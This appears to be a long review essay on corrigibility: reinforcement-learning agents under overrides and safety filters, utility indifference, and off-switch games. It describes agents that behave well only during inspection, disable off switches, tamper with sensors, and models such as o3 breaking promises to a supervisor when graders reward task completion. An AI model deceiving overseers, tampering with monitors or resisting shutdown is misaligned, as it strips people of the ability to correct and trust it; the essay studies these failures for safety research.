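An agent that always chose reality and did the job honestly would average 1.8. None of the four learned to do this. The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents were caught by the supervisor every time. The Empirical Sarsa agent avoided the abort by staying in the simulation, where nobody intervened, but it didn't change the behaviour that would have got it caught. Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaves well during inspection but misbehaves afterwards.

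The algorithm did not need to understand supervisors to learn that policy. It tried variations and kept the ones with higher total reward, and the deceptive variation had the highest total available. Langlois and Everitt say the algorithms with the lowest reward are arguably the most desirable here, because the overseer can see from their constant failures that the reward is flawed.

### The off switch and the whisky

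The other two tasks come from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a collection of eight kinds of safety problem, each set on a grid of at most ten squares by ten. Each task has a reward that the agent sees and a separate, hidden measure of performance. Leike and colleagues trained two deep-learning agents of the time on the tasks. Both learned to collect the visible reward fairly well, but they did poorly by the hidden measure wherever it differed from the reward.

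In the off-switch task, the agent must cross a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. Its route passes through a narrow corridor, where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held in place until the episode ends at step 100, so it loses about 100 points in an interrupted episode. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but pressing it requires a longer walk. The designers want an agent that doesn't press the button.

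In the whisky task, the agent is heading for gold worth 50 points and can pick up a flask of whisky worth 5 on the way. If it drinks, 90% of its later moves become random, so it takes far longer to reach the gold. The designers want it to walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt trained the four algorithms on the off-switch task and on a smaller version of the whisky task, with 15 runs of 100 million steps each. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. The Virtual Sarsa runs were somewhat unstable, and some alternated between strategies late in training.

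The pattern follows from the theory because whisky and interruptions both make the executed action differ from the chosen one. An algorithm that leaves out the effect of interruptions therefore also leaves out the effect of whisky. In the factory, the equivalent of whisky might be a fast arm movement that wears out a joint, so that the arm no longer goes where the agent sends it. An agent that learned to disregard overrides might wreck its own arms, because it would value each plan as if the arms still worked.

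An agent can get both tasks right if the designers separate damage from overrides beforehand. In the training data, they can treat damage as a fact about the plant, by recording the command the agent issued, and treat an override as a modified action. This works only if the modification depends on just the state and the chosen action, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor who simulates the whole policy.

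These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The agents moved around a few dozen squares, and most stored what they learned in a table. The theorems about the update rules still hold, but they describe what an algorithm converges to after unlimited training. A large neural network may behave differently in a situation it has never encountered.

### Training through a safety filter

Robotics researchers call a safety submodule a *safety filter*, and in recent years many of them have taken the opposite approach to Orseau and Armstrong. They treat the filter as part of the environment and want the agent to learn about it. They worry that an agent that hasn't learned about the filter may waste effort by repeatedly issuing commands that the filter blocks, making the machine jerk back and forth between the agent's commands and the filter's corrections.

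Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter need not keep an agent from reaching its best performance, contrary to a common belief in the field. Their theorem requires a *perfect* filter, which replaces every command that would take the plant out of the states from which it can stay safe and passes every other command unchanged. The theorem also assumes that the filter and the plant stay the same over time, rewards are bounded, every training episode starts in a safe state, and the same filter remains in place after training.

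An agent behind the filter can't do better than the best safe policy, because the filter turns whatever the agent orders into safe behaviour. The agent can match the best safe policy, because the filter leaves that policy's actions unchanged. Any algorithm that would converge without the filter also converges with it.

In the oven example, the highest safe heater setting was 70%. An agent that learns to order 70% gets 70%, so the submodule doesn't reduce its output. A submodule that raises false alarms is imperfect in this sense, though. When the engineers allowed for errors in the thermometer and the model, the highest allowed setting fell to 53%. On a day when both happened to be accurate, the agent would lose output it could have produced safely.

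Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars, or circle quickly inside a square wall. They compared two learned filters. One predicted before each move whether the car could still come to a safe stop, and it allowed no violations in five runs of each task. The other relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than ordinary training did. With either filter, the car's final score was at least as high as with the unfiltered methods.

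The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best *safe* agent, so it doesn't rule out that the agent could gain from getting rid of the filter. In the earlier one-shift example, a perfect filter would leave safe running worth 80 units, and the agent could still gain 20 by bypassing the filter.

### Learning to work with the filter

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 compare agents that trained with a filter with agents that were given one only after training. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four-legged robots play a touchdown game on a field about five metres long. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In simulation, robots that had trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games, while robots trained by the best method without a filter won 56.0%.

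The researchers then added the same filter to the robots that had trained without it. In that game, these robots became safer, one group by 22 percentage points, and their win rates changed by no more than about 7 points. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, the win rate of the most successful robot trained without a filter fell from 68.1% to 46.0% when one was added. According to Wu and colleagues, these robots kept proposing unsafe moves in some situations and the filter kept interrupting their play, whereas robots trained with the filter had learned to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid unnecessary overrides. They report wins and safety violations but not how often the filter overrode the robots, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

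*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a simulated car on a circular course. An agent that trained through the filter, with no safety term in its reward, scored 19.20 on average. When the researchers removed the training through the filter but kept the filter, the score fell to 8.96 and the share of safe runs fell slightly. They also trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk while keeping clear of a protected area. It stayed clear in 99.95% of trials and kept 97% of the score of a robot with no filter.

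These agents learned to comply without being told to. When an agent gave an unsafe command, the submodule corrected it, which spoiled the agent's plan, and the agent stopped making plans of that sort. This is about the best outcome a plant engineer could hope for from training with a submodule.

### Dependence on the filter

An agent has little reason to learn to choose safe actions if a filter corrects its unsafe ones. Suppose the factory's submodule changes an unsafe heater setting to the nearest safe one. Orders for 90% and 70% then produce the same heat and the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. The agent may end up ordering full heat every time and relying on the submodule to lower it, in which case the oven will overheat if the submodule ever fails.

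Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this dependence in simulated drones flying a figure of eight. They trained some drones with a filter and deducted reward in proportion to the size of each correction, varying the weight of this penalty. They then tested every drone with and without the filter. The highest possible score was 250.

| Training | Score with the filter on | Score with the filter off |
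|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a light penalty, the drone flew well with the filter on but could hardly fly the course without it. With a penalty weight of 10, the average score no longer depended on the filter, although the results varied much more without it. A heavier penalty made the drone cautious and reduced its performance somewhat. With the filter off, every drone broke the safety limits at least some of the time, so a good score didn't mean that a drone could fly safely without it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues don't regard dependence on the filter as a problem as long as it stays on.

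The results are also relevant to tampering, although the study was not about it. If the drones had been able to switch off their filters, the one that trained without a filter would have gained about 22 points by doing so, while the one with the lightest penalty would have lost about 200. An agent that depends on its submodule has reason to keep it running, at least until it learns to manage without it. The heavier penalties removed that dependence, and so removed this protection against tampering. They also gave the drone a further reason to avoid corrections, by tampering if it could. Designers therefore have to weigh an agent that is helpless when the submodule fails against one that loses nothing by disabling it.

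### Whether these agents could have tampered

In the filter studies, the agent could not disable the filter or falsify its readings. In the theorem by Oh and colleagues, the filter is a fixed function of the true state and the command, so tampering is impossible by definition. The drones and robots were in much the same situation. They could avoid corrections only by issuing safer commands, and they learned to do so.

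The older grid tasks did offer such opportunities. One is the button in the off-switch task, which the algorithms whose updates counted interruptions learned to press. Another is the case of the policy that behaved well only in simulation. *AI Safety Gridworlds* also includes a garden in which the agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered. The plants dry out at random, and the agent can either keep watering them or put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered. Using the bucket earns the most reward without watering any plants, so it is roughly comparable to using the fan in the oven example.

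A less obvious opening is that an agent can exploit a learned filter's mistakes. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions. Training rewards any action that gets past the filter and scores well, whether the action was safe or the filter misjudged it. The filters in the recent robot studies are neural networks too. Zhang and colleagues note that theirs has no formal guarantee, and the touchdown robots of Wu and colleagues still broke a safety rule in about one simulated game in ten. Some of those failures may be plain errors, but an agent under strong pressure to win could learn to find more of them.

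The evidence that agents learn to cooperate with a filter comes from settings where only cooperation worked. A factory could recreate those settings with a sealed thermometer and a separate computer. If the agent controlled the ventilation, its situation would be closer to the off-switch task, where the outcome depended on the algorithm.

### From small agents to large models

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning, mostly with *policy-gradient* methods, which make a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Leike and colleagues list policy gradient and Sarsa among the methods that are not safely interruptible without modification. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could be easily fixed. If a developer trained a large model in a plant where overrides lowered its reward, it would be safest to assume that the overrides affected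 what it learned.

Large models also differ from the grid agents in what they have learned from text, which no update rule captures. Their training data includes descriptions of how AI systems are trained, and they can infer what a scoring program probably rewards in a situation they have never encountered, whereas a grid agent has to come across the button by chance before it can learn to press it.

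*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies how this ability affects a model's behaviour. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's outputs, and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the request shows that the grader rewards even ones. The model gives an even number.

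Reward-seeking is usually invisible, because a grader mostly rewards what the developers want. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either, since models sometimes recognize the question as a test and give the answer they think the tester is looking for. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred some behaviour $f$ and another authority, such as the developer's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model shows behaviour $f$ when the grader prefers it and the developer doesn't, the measure of reward-seeking is

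$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The method gives a negative number for a model that follows its developer and a positive number for one that follows its grader. It was tested on models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, saved at different points during a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can finish the job only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time if its documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they had described one that rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew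 from 16 percentage points to 78. In 14 coding tests where the grader and other authorities disagreed on harmless matters of style, the model's tendency to side with the grader also tended to grow during training.

The gaps are more reliable than the individual figures. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often that it became more prominent. Training in cheating strengthened the effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in an open-weight OpenAI model and 86 in a version that had learned to cheat on tests for reward.

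None of these tests involved an override. A grader scores what a model has done, whereas a safety submodule replaces a command before the machines carry it out. But the tests are still relevant to whether an agent would act on a reason to resist. In the grid tasks, the link between reward and behaviour depended on the update rule. In o3, the link grew stronger as training went on and depended on the model's beliefs. A factory agent like the late version of o3 would probably leave the thermometer alone as long as it believed its graders punished tampering. If it came to believe they counted only finished units, it might use the fan even if it had never done so in training.

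The engineers could not easily tell this agent from one that cared about the limits, since both would behave well wherever the graders rewarded it. Højmark and colleagues expect that more varied training tasks will not be enough to remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what its graders reward will score well on those tasks too. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5, a newer model than o3, internally distinguishes environments that are easy to cheat in from those that are not, and that this distinction sharpened during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

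## Compensating the agent for being overruled

An agent that loses nothing when the submodule takes over has no reason to prevent it. The designers could try to make up the agent's loss by crediting it, after each override, with whatever it lost. The credit exists only in the agent's objective, so nobody has to produce any extra goods. Researchers call this approach *utility indifference*.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed this compensation for an AI whose goals nobody fully understands. In his example, a person holds a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against humanity. A capable AI would neutralize the explosives or the person before turning. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would skip that step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail. The designers would need to be able to modify the AI's objective, but they wouldn't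 need to understand it.

### The correction term

Armstrong compares possible worlds that share the same history up to some random event, such as a coin toss. He adds a correction to the agent's utility in the worlds where the event happens, so that they are worth as much, on average, as the worlds where it doesn't. The correction is the same whatever the agent does afterwards, and, as Arbital's *Utility indifference* points out, adding a constant to an objective doesn't change how an agent behaves.

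Soares and colleagues adapt the idea to their three-step model of the stop button. The agent's objective becomes

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button,}\\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody does,} \end{cases}$$

with the correction

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a].$$

Here $a$ is the agent's first action, $U_N$ is its normal objective, and $U_S$ is the objective that makes it shut down. The first term of $f(a)$ is the average value of the normal objective when the agent takes action $a$ and nobody presses the button. The second is the average value of the shutdown objective when it takes $a$ and somebody does press the button. The agent gains what it would have had without the press and gives up what it expects from shutting down.

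The expected value of $a$ is now the first term alone, however likely a press is. In the earlier stop-button example, normal work was worth 10 without a press, and preventing or provoking a press was worth 9. With the correction, these values stay the same whatever the chance of a press, so the agent works normally. The correction also changes with the agent's prospects, so a large order doesn't upset the balance as it did when the designers had to choose a fixed value for shutdown.

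### The compensated factory

In the factory, an override reduces a risky shift from 100 units to 30, so the correction adds 70. Every risky shift then counts as 100 for the agent, whether or not the submodule takes over. Aiming the fan at the thermometer loses 5 units and gains nothing, so the agent has no reason to do it.

But a safe shift is still worth only 80. The agent therefore runs every shift the risky way, and the submodule takes over in 40% of them. The plant's real output averages 72 units per shift, less than it would make by running safely. The agent doesn't respond to this loss because its objective adds 28 units of credit to make up for it.

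Safety now depends on the submodule alone. Suppose it misses one in every 100 dangerous shifts. If 40 of every 100 shifts are dangerous, a dangerous shift gets through about once every 250 shifts. This is far better than the uncompensated agent with the fan, which lets through 35 in every 100. It is worse than an uncompensated agent that can't reach the thermometer, because that agent runs safely. Compensation therefore makes sense only if the designers doubt that they can keep the agent away from the sensors.

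A smaller credit doesn't help. If the designers add less than about 56 units to each overridden shift, tampering is still the agent's best option. Above that, its best option is risky running without tampering. Safe running isn't the best option at any credit, because tampering is worth at least 91.5 even without one.

### When a stop coincides with bad news

Soares and colleagues found a flaw in their own formula. It averages the normal objective only over the cases in which nobody presses the button, so the agent acts as though nobody ever will. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent can first build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so by the formula, building the arm is worth 10, although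 the coin is still just as likely to land tails. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck, so that somebody else would press the button.

Arbital describes a similar failure in a scheme that gives the two objectives fixed weights, such as 75% and 25%. The agent would buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and act as though this gave it a 75% chance of winning.

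In the factory, the agent doesn't need to build the arm because the submodule already takes over when a shift is going wrong. Suppose that, without an override, half of those shifts would end in an oven fire and be worth −200, bringing the average for those shifts to −50. The 2015 formula leaves them out of its average because the submodule stops them all, so a risky shift still counts as 100. The agent would run the ovens hot no matter how many fires it expected the submodule to prevent.

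Armstrong's original version avoids this flaw by comparing worlds with identical histories, but it needs an event that could go either way. Armstrong recommends something like a quantum measurement. A submodule with a fixed rule always reacts the same way to the same history, so the correction has no second outcome to compare. Holtman ran into a related problem when simulating the 2015 formula. If the agent is certain that a press is coming, the average over cases without a press is undefined, like a division by zero.

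### Calculating the correction at the moment of the stop

Soares and colleagues suggested that the agent might instead calculate what would have happened if the button had not been pressed. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a version that starts from the situation at the moment the agent's objective changes. Their agent receives a corrective reward just after the change. They prove that it pursues the first objective as well as possible before the change and does the same for the second afterwards.

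The method applies, for example, to a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. If a single reward covers both jobs, the robot gives everybody a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. If it receives a corrective reward between the two jobs, it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

Holtman's correction, for a stop that may come at any time, is

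$$f_c(x) = V_N(x) - V_S(x),$$

where $x$ is the state of the world when somebody has just pressed the button. $V_N(x)$ is the reward an agent could expect from that point if it followed the normal objective, and $V_S(x)$ is the same for the objective that applies after a stop.

This greatly improves the fire example. At the moment of an override, an uninterrupted shift would be worth −50 on average and the overridden one is worth 30, so the correction is a deduction of 80. Risky running is then worth

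$$0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times (-50) = 40,$$

and the agent prefers a safe shift at 80. Tampering still gains nothing. With these figures, the agent runs safely whenever a fire would have followed more than one in six of the overrides.

The improvement depends on the agent's objective including the damage. If the danger is fumes that don't reduce output, a risky shift is again worth 100. A properly calculated correction restores the agent's own reasons for caution but doesn't add new ones.

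### Holtman's car factory

Holtman tested this design on a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people stop wanting petrol cars and press a button. From then on, the agent loses 2 points for each petrol car it builds. In any step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the rest of its capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

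Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect. When one step of lobbying delayed the button press by two steps, the factory went on making petrol cars until it closed. With Holtman's correction, the agent never lobbied. It built petrol cars for six steps and then electric ones, however effective lobbying was.

Holtman also simulated the coin and the arm. The agent could build an arm that would press the button if the agent lost a bet, and then bet a step's production, making 20 cars if it won and none if it lost. With a correction based on the 2015 formula, the agent took the bet at every probability of winning Holtman tried, down to 30%, but with Holtman's correction it did so only when the chance of winning was at least even. It remained indifferent to the arm, so it could still cause the button to be pressed as a side effect of a bet it found worthwhile.

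The compensated agent still plans as though nobody will press the button. In one run, it stopped production at the sixth step to build a faster petrol line. The press came at the end of that step, so it never used the line. The agent had predicted the press perfectly, but the compensation made the prediction irrelevant to its investments. The Q-learning agent that kept ordering hot runs disregarded overrides in much the same way. A compensated factory agent might fill the ovens just before a stop it knew was coming, leaving the backup controller with a full load of half-cured parts.

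### Keeping the safety equipment working

Compensation also removes the agent's reason to make overrides go well. Suppose the brakes on the belt are wearing out, and repairing them would lower the shift's value by half a unit. If they fail during an override, the shift is worth −500 instead of 30. The correction rises from 70 to 600, so the agent still counts the shift as 100 and won't make the repair.

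Soares and colleagues prove that, under their formula, the agent takes any action that is slightly better for the normal objective, however much worse it makes a shutdown. The same applies to anything the agent builds. If a new belt program runs slightly faster without a stop function, the agent leaves the function out. Arbital traces the problem to the correction, which subtracts the shutdown objective, and offers the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

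Soares and colleagues expected this flaw to be harder to fix than the one with the coin, because it follows from how the correction balances the two cases. They also saw a conflict between two of their requirements, because an agent can't follow its normal objective exactly until somebody presses the button and also give up some of that objective to stay stoppable.

*Human Control* lists conditions under which indifference is still enough. The people in charge must be vigilant and able to stop the agent and everything it has built, whatever it did earlier. The agent must regard every instruction as possible and must lose nothing by being cautious. In the factory, the worn brakes would violate at least the last condition, since keeping them in order takes half a unit.

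Holtman argues that part of the problem comes from the 2015 model, which places the agent's objective outside the world, where nothing can alter it. In Holtman's model, the agent can rewrite its objective but has a reason not to. The correction assumes the agent still has its original stop objective. If the agent rewrote that objective, it would do worse by the original standard after the button was pressed, and the correction wouldn't compensate for the loss.

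Compensation protects the objective but not the equipment. In another simulation, a fault was going to disable the electric line at the tenth step, and the agent could prevent it by giving up one car. The uncompensated agent gave up the car, but the compensated agent didn't, and the factory made nothing after the fault. Holtman therefore adds a second term, which deducts 10,000 points in any state from which the agent could no longer reach a set minimum on the stop objective. With that term, the agent gave up the car. It also chose to build a second production line that it could stop over one that it couldn't, whereas without the term it had been indifferent between them.

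Holtman proves that, under certain conditions, the agent with both terms behaves as intended before and after a press. One condition is that nothing in its world forces or tempts it to change its objective. The rest of the argument for corrigibility depends partly on how engineers build the button and what the stop objective measures. For example, the stop objective in the simulation counts finished petrol cars, so it gives the agent no reason to make a separate engine-building line stoppable. Holtman expects advanced agents to keep such lines under control anyway, because the agents may later want to use the lines for something else. In the baking factory, the designers would have to anticipate what could go wrong during an override and include all of it in the minimum.

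The agent can also have an incentive to manipulate the correction. Holtman found that the agent could gain by building a device that sabotages electric production if it detects the stop objective in the agent's software. The device would operate only in the hypothetical calculation of $V_S(x)$, lowering that value and raising the compensation. It would never operate in reality, because the agent's software would still contain the combined objective. Holtman changed the calculation so that the device could no longer distinguish the two cases, and proved that the revised agent doesn't need the conditions that had ruled out such devices.

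### How easily other incentives tip the balance

An indifferent agent has no reason to tamper to avoid overrides, but it may tamper for other reasons. Suppose aiming the fan at the thermometer also cools an overheating motor, which adds 6 units to the shift. Using the fan subtracts 5, so risky running is worth 101 with the fan and 100 without it. The agent therefore uses the fan, and as a side effect the submodule can no longer detect the true temperature.

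In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives the example of an AI that learns what a person wants but may have an error in its reward function. The AI receives compensation for shutting down only once it reaches a state in which somebody can press the button. If avoiding that state would slightly reduce its reward, it lets itself be shut down. If avoiding the state would slightly increase its reward, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it does so and causes serious harm. Carey also considers keeping the AI exactly indifferent to shutdown at all times, but then its objective often doesn't determine what it will do. It could let the person decide whenever it is indifferent, but it would then defer whenever its actions could affect a shutdown, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

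Holtman's simulations show the same sensitivity. The agent disabled or pressed the button when doing so raised a step's production by 1%, but not when it reduced production by 1%. Holtman proposes making interference take a lot of effort. For example, the agent might keep its normal objective only while it receives regular messages signed with a secret key, and treat silence as a stop order. To disable this button, it would have to steal the key or break the encryption.

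An agent may also have little reason to keep the correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that their agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. They suggest making the correction slightly too generous, so that the agent would lose reward by deleting it. Their switch comes at a fixed time, but if the agent could influence the timing, the extra reward would give it a small reason to cause the switch. In Holtman's simulation, an outsider offered the agent extra petrol cars in exchange for giving up the correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then began lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its objective, it required more than 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that too large a penalty would lead an agent to devote excessive resources to guarding against unlikely accidents, and would let anyone extort cars from it with a barely credible threat.

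### Whether the narrow problem is solved

Raemon's *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) recounts a concerted attempt by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to solve the problem. A commenter on the post argues that a corrected form of indifference fully solves the narrow problem of switching an agent from one objective to another at any moment without giving it a reason to control the switch.

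In the commenter's example, a man named Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London, and when he arrives he earns £1 for every minute left until midnight. A woman carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10 for the longer walk. Since his expected earnings stay the same, he has no reason to take the button from her or to press it himself.

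The claim is right about that problem and agrees with Armstrong and O'Rourke's result. In a separate forum comment, Holtman also calls the 2015 work a failed attempt and says the 2017 work contains a correct design. The coin example is therefore no longer a good objection to indifference in general, only to formulas that average over the cases where the button isn't pressed.

The narrow problem leaves out preparation, though. The commenter points out that Bob wouldn't spend even a second on a route that passes near both places. A factory agent likewise wouldn't keep a rack free for half-cured parts, even if doing so had almost no downside and saved a batch at every override. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a forum post, suggests this limitation is hard to avoid. It proves that no agent can robustly and coherently be indifferent to an event such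 as shutdown and also meet a condition for sensible choices between actions that make the event equally likely. Keeping a rack free is such a choice because it doesn't change the chance of an override but improves what happens if one comes.

The solution also takes both objectives as given, so somebody still has to write a stop objective that produces a safe stop. Holtman suggests an easier one, which makes the agent quickly accept an authorized update to its normal objective. People can then specify how to stop when they know the circumstances.

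For an automatic override, compensation's most important omission is that it doesn't encourage compliance. Bob's employer doesn't mind how often the button is pressed, but the factory's engineers want the agent to keep the ovens cool enough that the submodule rarely has to act. Compensation gives the agent no reason to do this beyond avoiding the damage its normal objective already counts. Somebody also has to estimate what each interrupted shift would have been worth, and the agent may be able to tamper with that estimate instead of the thermometer.

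## Other ways to make an agent accept an override

Other designs change the agent's objective more deeply than compensation does. The agent might treat an override as information about what the engineers want, or rank obedience above any amount of output. It might have no preference between a long run and a short one, or even aim to be shut down.

### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is unsure what a person wants. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's score is the value of the result to the person.

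Suppose the factory agent is considering a new curing recipe. It is 60% sure that the fumes are harmless, in which case the batch is worth 100 to the engineers. Otherwise the fumes will injure someone, and the batch is worth −200. Running the batch without the submodule's approval has an expected value of

$$0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 200 = -20,$$

and cancelling it is worth 0. If the agent submits the command to a submodule that always judges correctly, a good batch goes ahead and a bad one doesn't, so submitting is worth $0.6 \times 100 = 60$. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the submodule working.

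In general, let $U$ be the action's value to the people concerned and $\pi(U)$ the probability that the judge allows an action of that value. The agent's gain from deferring is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfect judge this gain is never negative, and is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The result depends on the judge's decision being linked to the action's value. If the submodule tripped at random, the agent would never gain by submitting a command instead of choosing the better of acting and stopping.

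Now suppose the submodule blocks half of the good batches and lets through a tenth of the bad ones.

| Agent's confidence that the batch is good | Run it | Cancel it | Submit it to a perfect judge | Submit it to the flawed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −20 | 0 | 60 | 22 |
| 95% | 85 | 0 | 95 | 46.5 |

At 60% confidence, the agent still submits the command. At 95%, it expects 85 from running the batch and only 46.5 from submitting the command, so it has a reason to bypass the submodule. With this judge, the agent submits the command only if its confidence is between about 29% and 78%. Below that range, it cancels the batch itself.

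False alarms weaken the agent's reason to defer more than missed bad batches do. If the submodule still missed a tenth of the bad batches, an agent that was 95% confident would defer as long as the submodule blocked fewer than about 9.5% of the good ones. At 99% confidence, that limit falls to about 1.8%, whether or not the confidence is justified.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the case where the agent's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

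$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how strongly the judge's approval responds to the action's value. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if $C$, the event that the judge overrules the agent's best guess, happened at random. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a very poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

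In the 2016 simulations, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as unsure as possible. More uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had many options. Too little uncertainty is also a problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports 1,000 simulations of robots that learned a person's values from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred.

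A small chance of error is enough to end deference. Neth's hotel-booking robot stops asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. Neth also distinguishes asking for an answer from obeying it. If the robot could hear the answer and then decide for itself, it would lose nothing by listening. But with a 2% error rate, it would book the room whichever answer it heard.

One reply is that an agent with good grounds for distrusting its judge should sometimes act alone. Neth accepts that this can be rational if the agent's initial beliefs are reasonable. But engineers want an override most when the agent is confident and wrong. The off-switch game was also attractive because designers didn't have to write a perfect objective, and now they have to give the agent the right initial beliefs, which may be just as hard.

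Whether an agent should wait for approval also depends on what each party can observe. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant with a program for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the program suits an old or a new operating system, and the person knows which system the computer runs. An old program on the new system fails harmlessly, but a new program on the old system crashes the computer. Even though both parties want the same thing and the person judges perfectly, the best plan is for the assistant to run old programs without asking and wait for approval only with new ones. This plan scores 1.75 on average, compared with 1 if the assistant always waits.

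Garber and colleagues also prove that if one party's observations add nothing to the other's, the better-informed party can make every decision at no loss. An agent therefore never needs to defer to a submodule that reads only the thermometer the agent also reads. An air sensor that only the submodule can read would give the agent a reason to defer about fumes. But in some versions of the game, giving the overseer more information, or the AI less, makes the AI defer less.

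Unlike compensation, this design can encourage an agent to comply. If the engineers set a limit of 250 °C, an agent that cares about their wishes can treat the limit as evidence that hotter ovens are dangerous, and stay below it without waiting for an override. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot that can learn about those wishes in other ways might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

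### Obedience before output

An agent that obeys a stop order whatever it believes doesn't need to trust the judge. Benavoli and colleagues study how to express this obedience as an objective by adding a stop order to the off-switch game. They assume that the value of obeying doesn't depend on the task, as with an emergency stop, so the robot's score is the value of its task plus a bonus $\gamma$ for obeying.

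They prove that the bonus has to depend on what the person has ordered. The robot gets the bonus for stopping after a stop order, and for continuing otherwise. A bonus that always rewarded stopping, or always rewarded continuing, would give the robot a reason to manipulate the button, as in Thornley's first theorem. A robot could easily learn the wrong bonus from examples of human choices. If the examples don't record whether somebody had ordered a stop, the robot will learn to favour whichever outcome people chose more often.

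The bonus must also exceed anything the agent could gain by disobeying. Suppose a stop order arrives when the factory agent has 100 safe shifts left, each worth 80, and stopping is worth nothing. Disobeying would gain it 8,000 units, so a bonus of 8,001 is enough. With 101 shifts left, it would gain 8,080 and so would disobey. A finite bonus can work for a fixed set of tasks, but a long enough job outweighs it. With an infinite bonus, the agent would obey but could no longer tell a good shift from a mediocre one, because infinity plus 100 is no more than infinity plus 80.

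Benavoli and colleagues therefore replace the single score with an ordered pair $(o, v)$, where $o$ is 1 if the agent follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and $v$ is the value of its work. The agent prefers $(o, v)$ to $(o', v')$ if

$$o > o', \quad \text{or} \quad o = o' \text{ and } v > v'.$$

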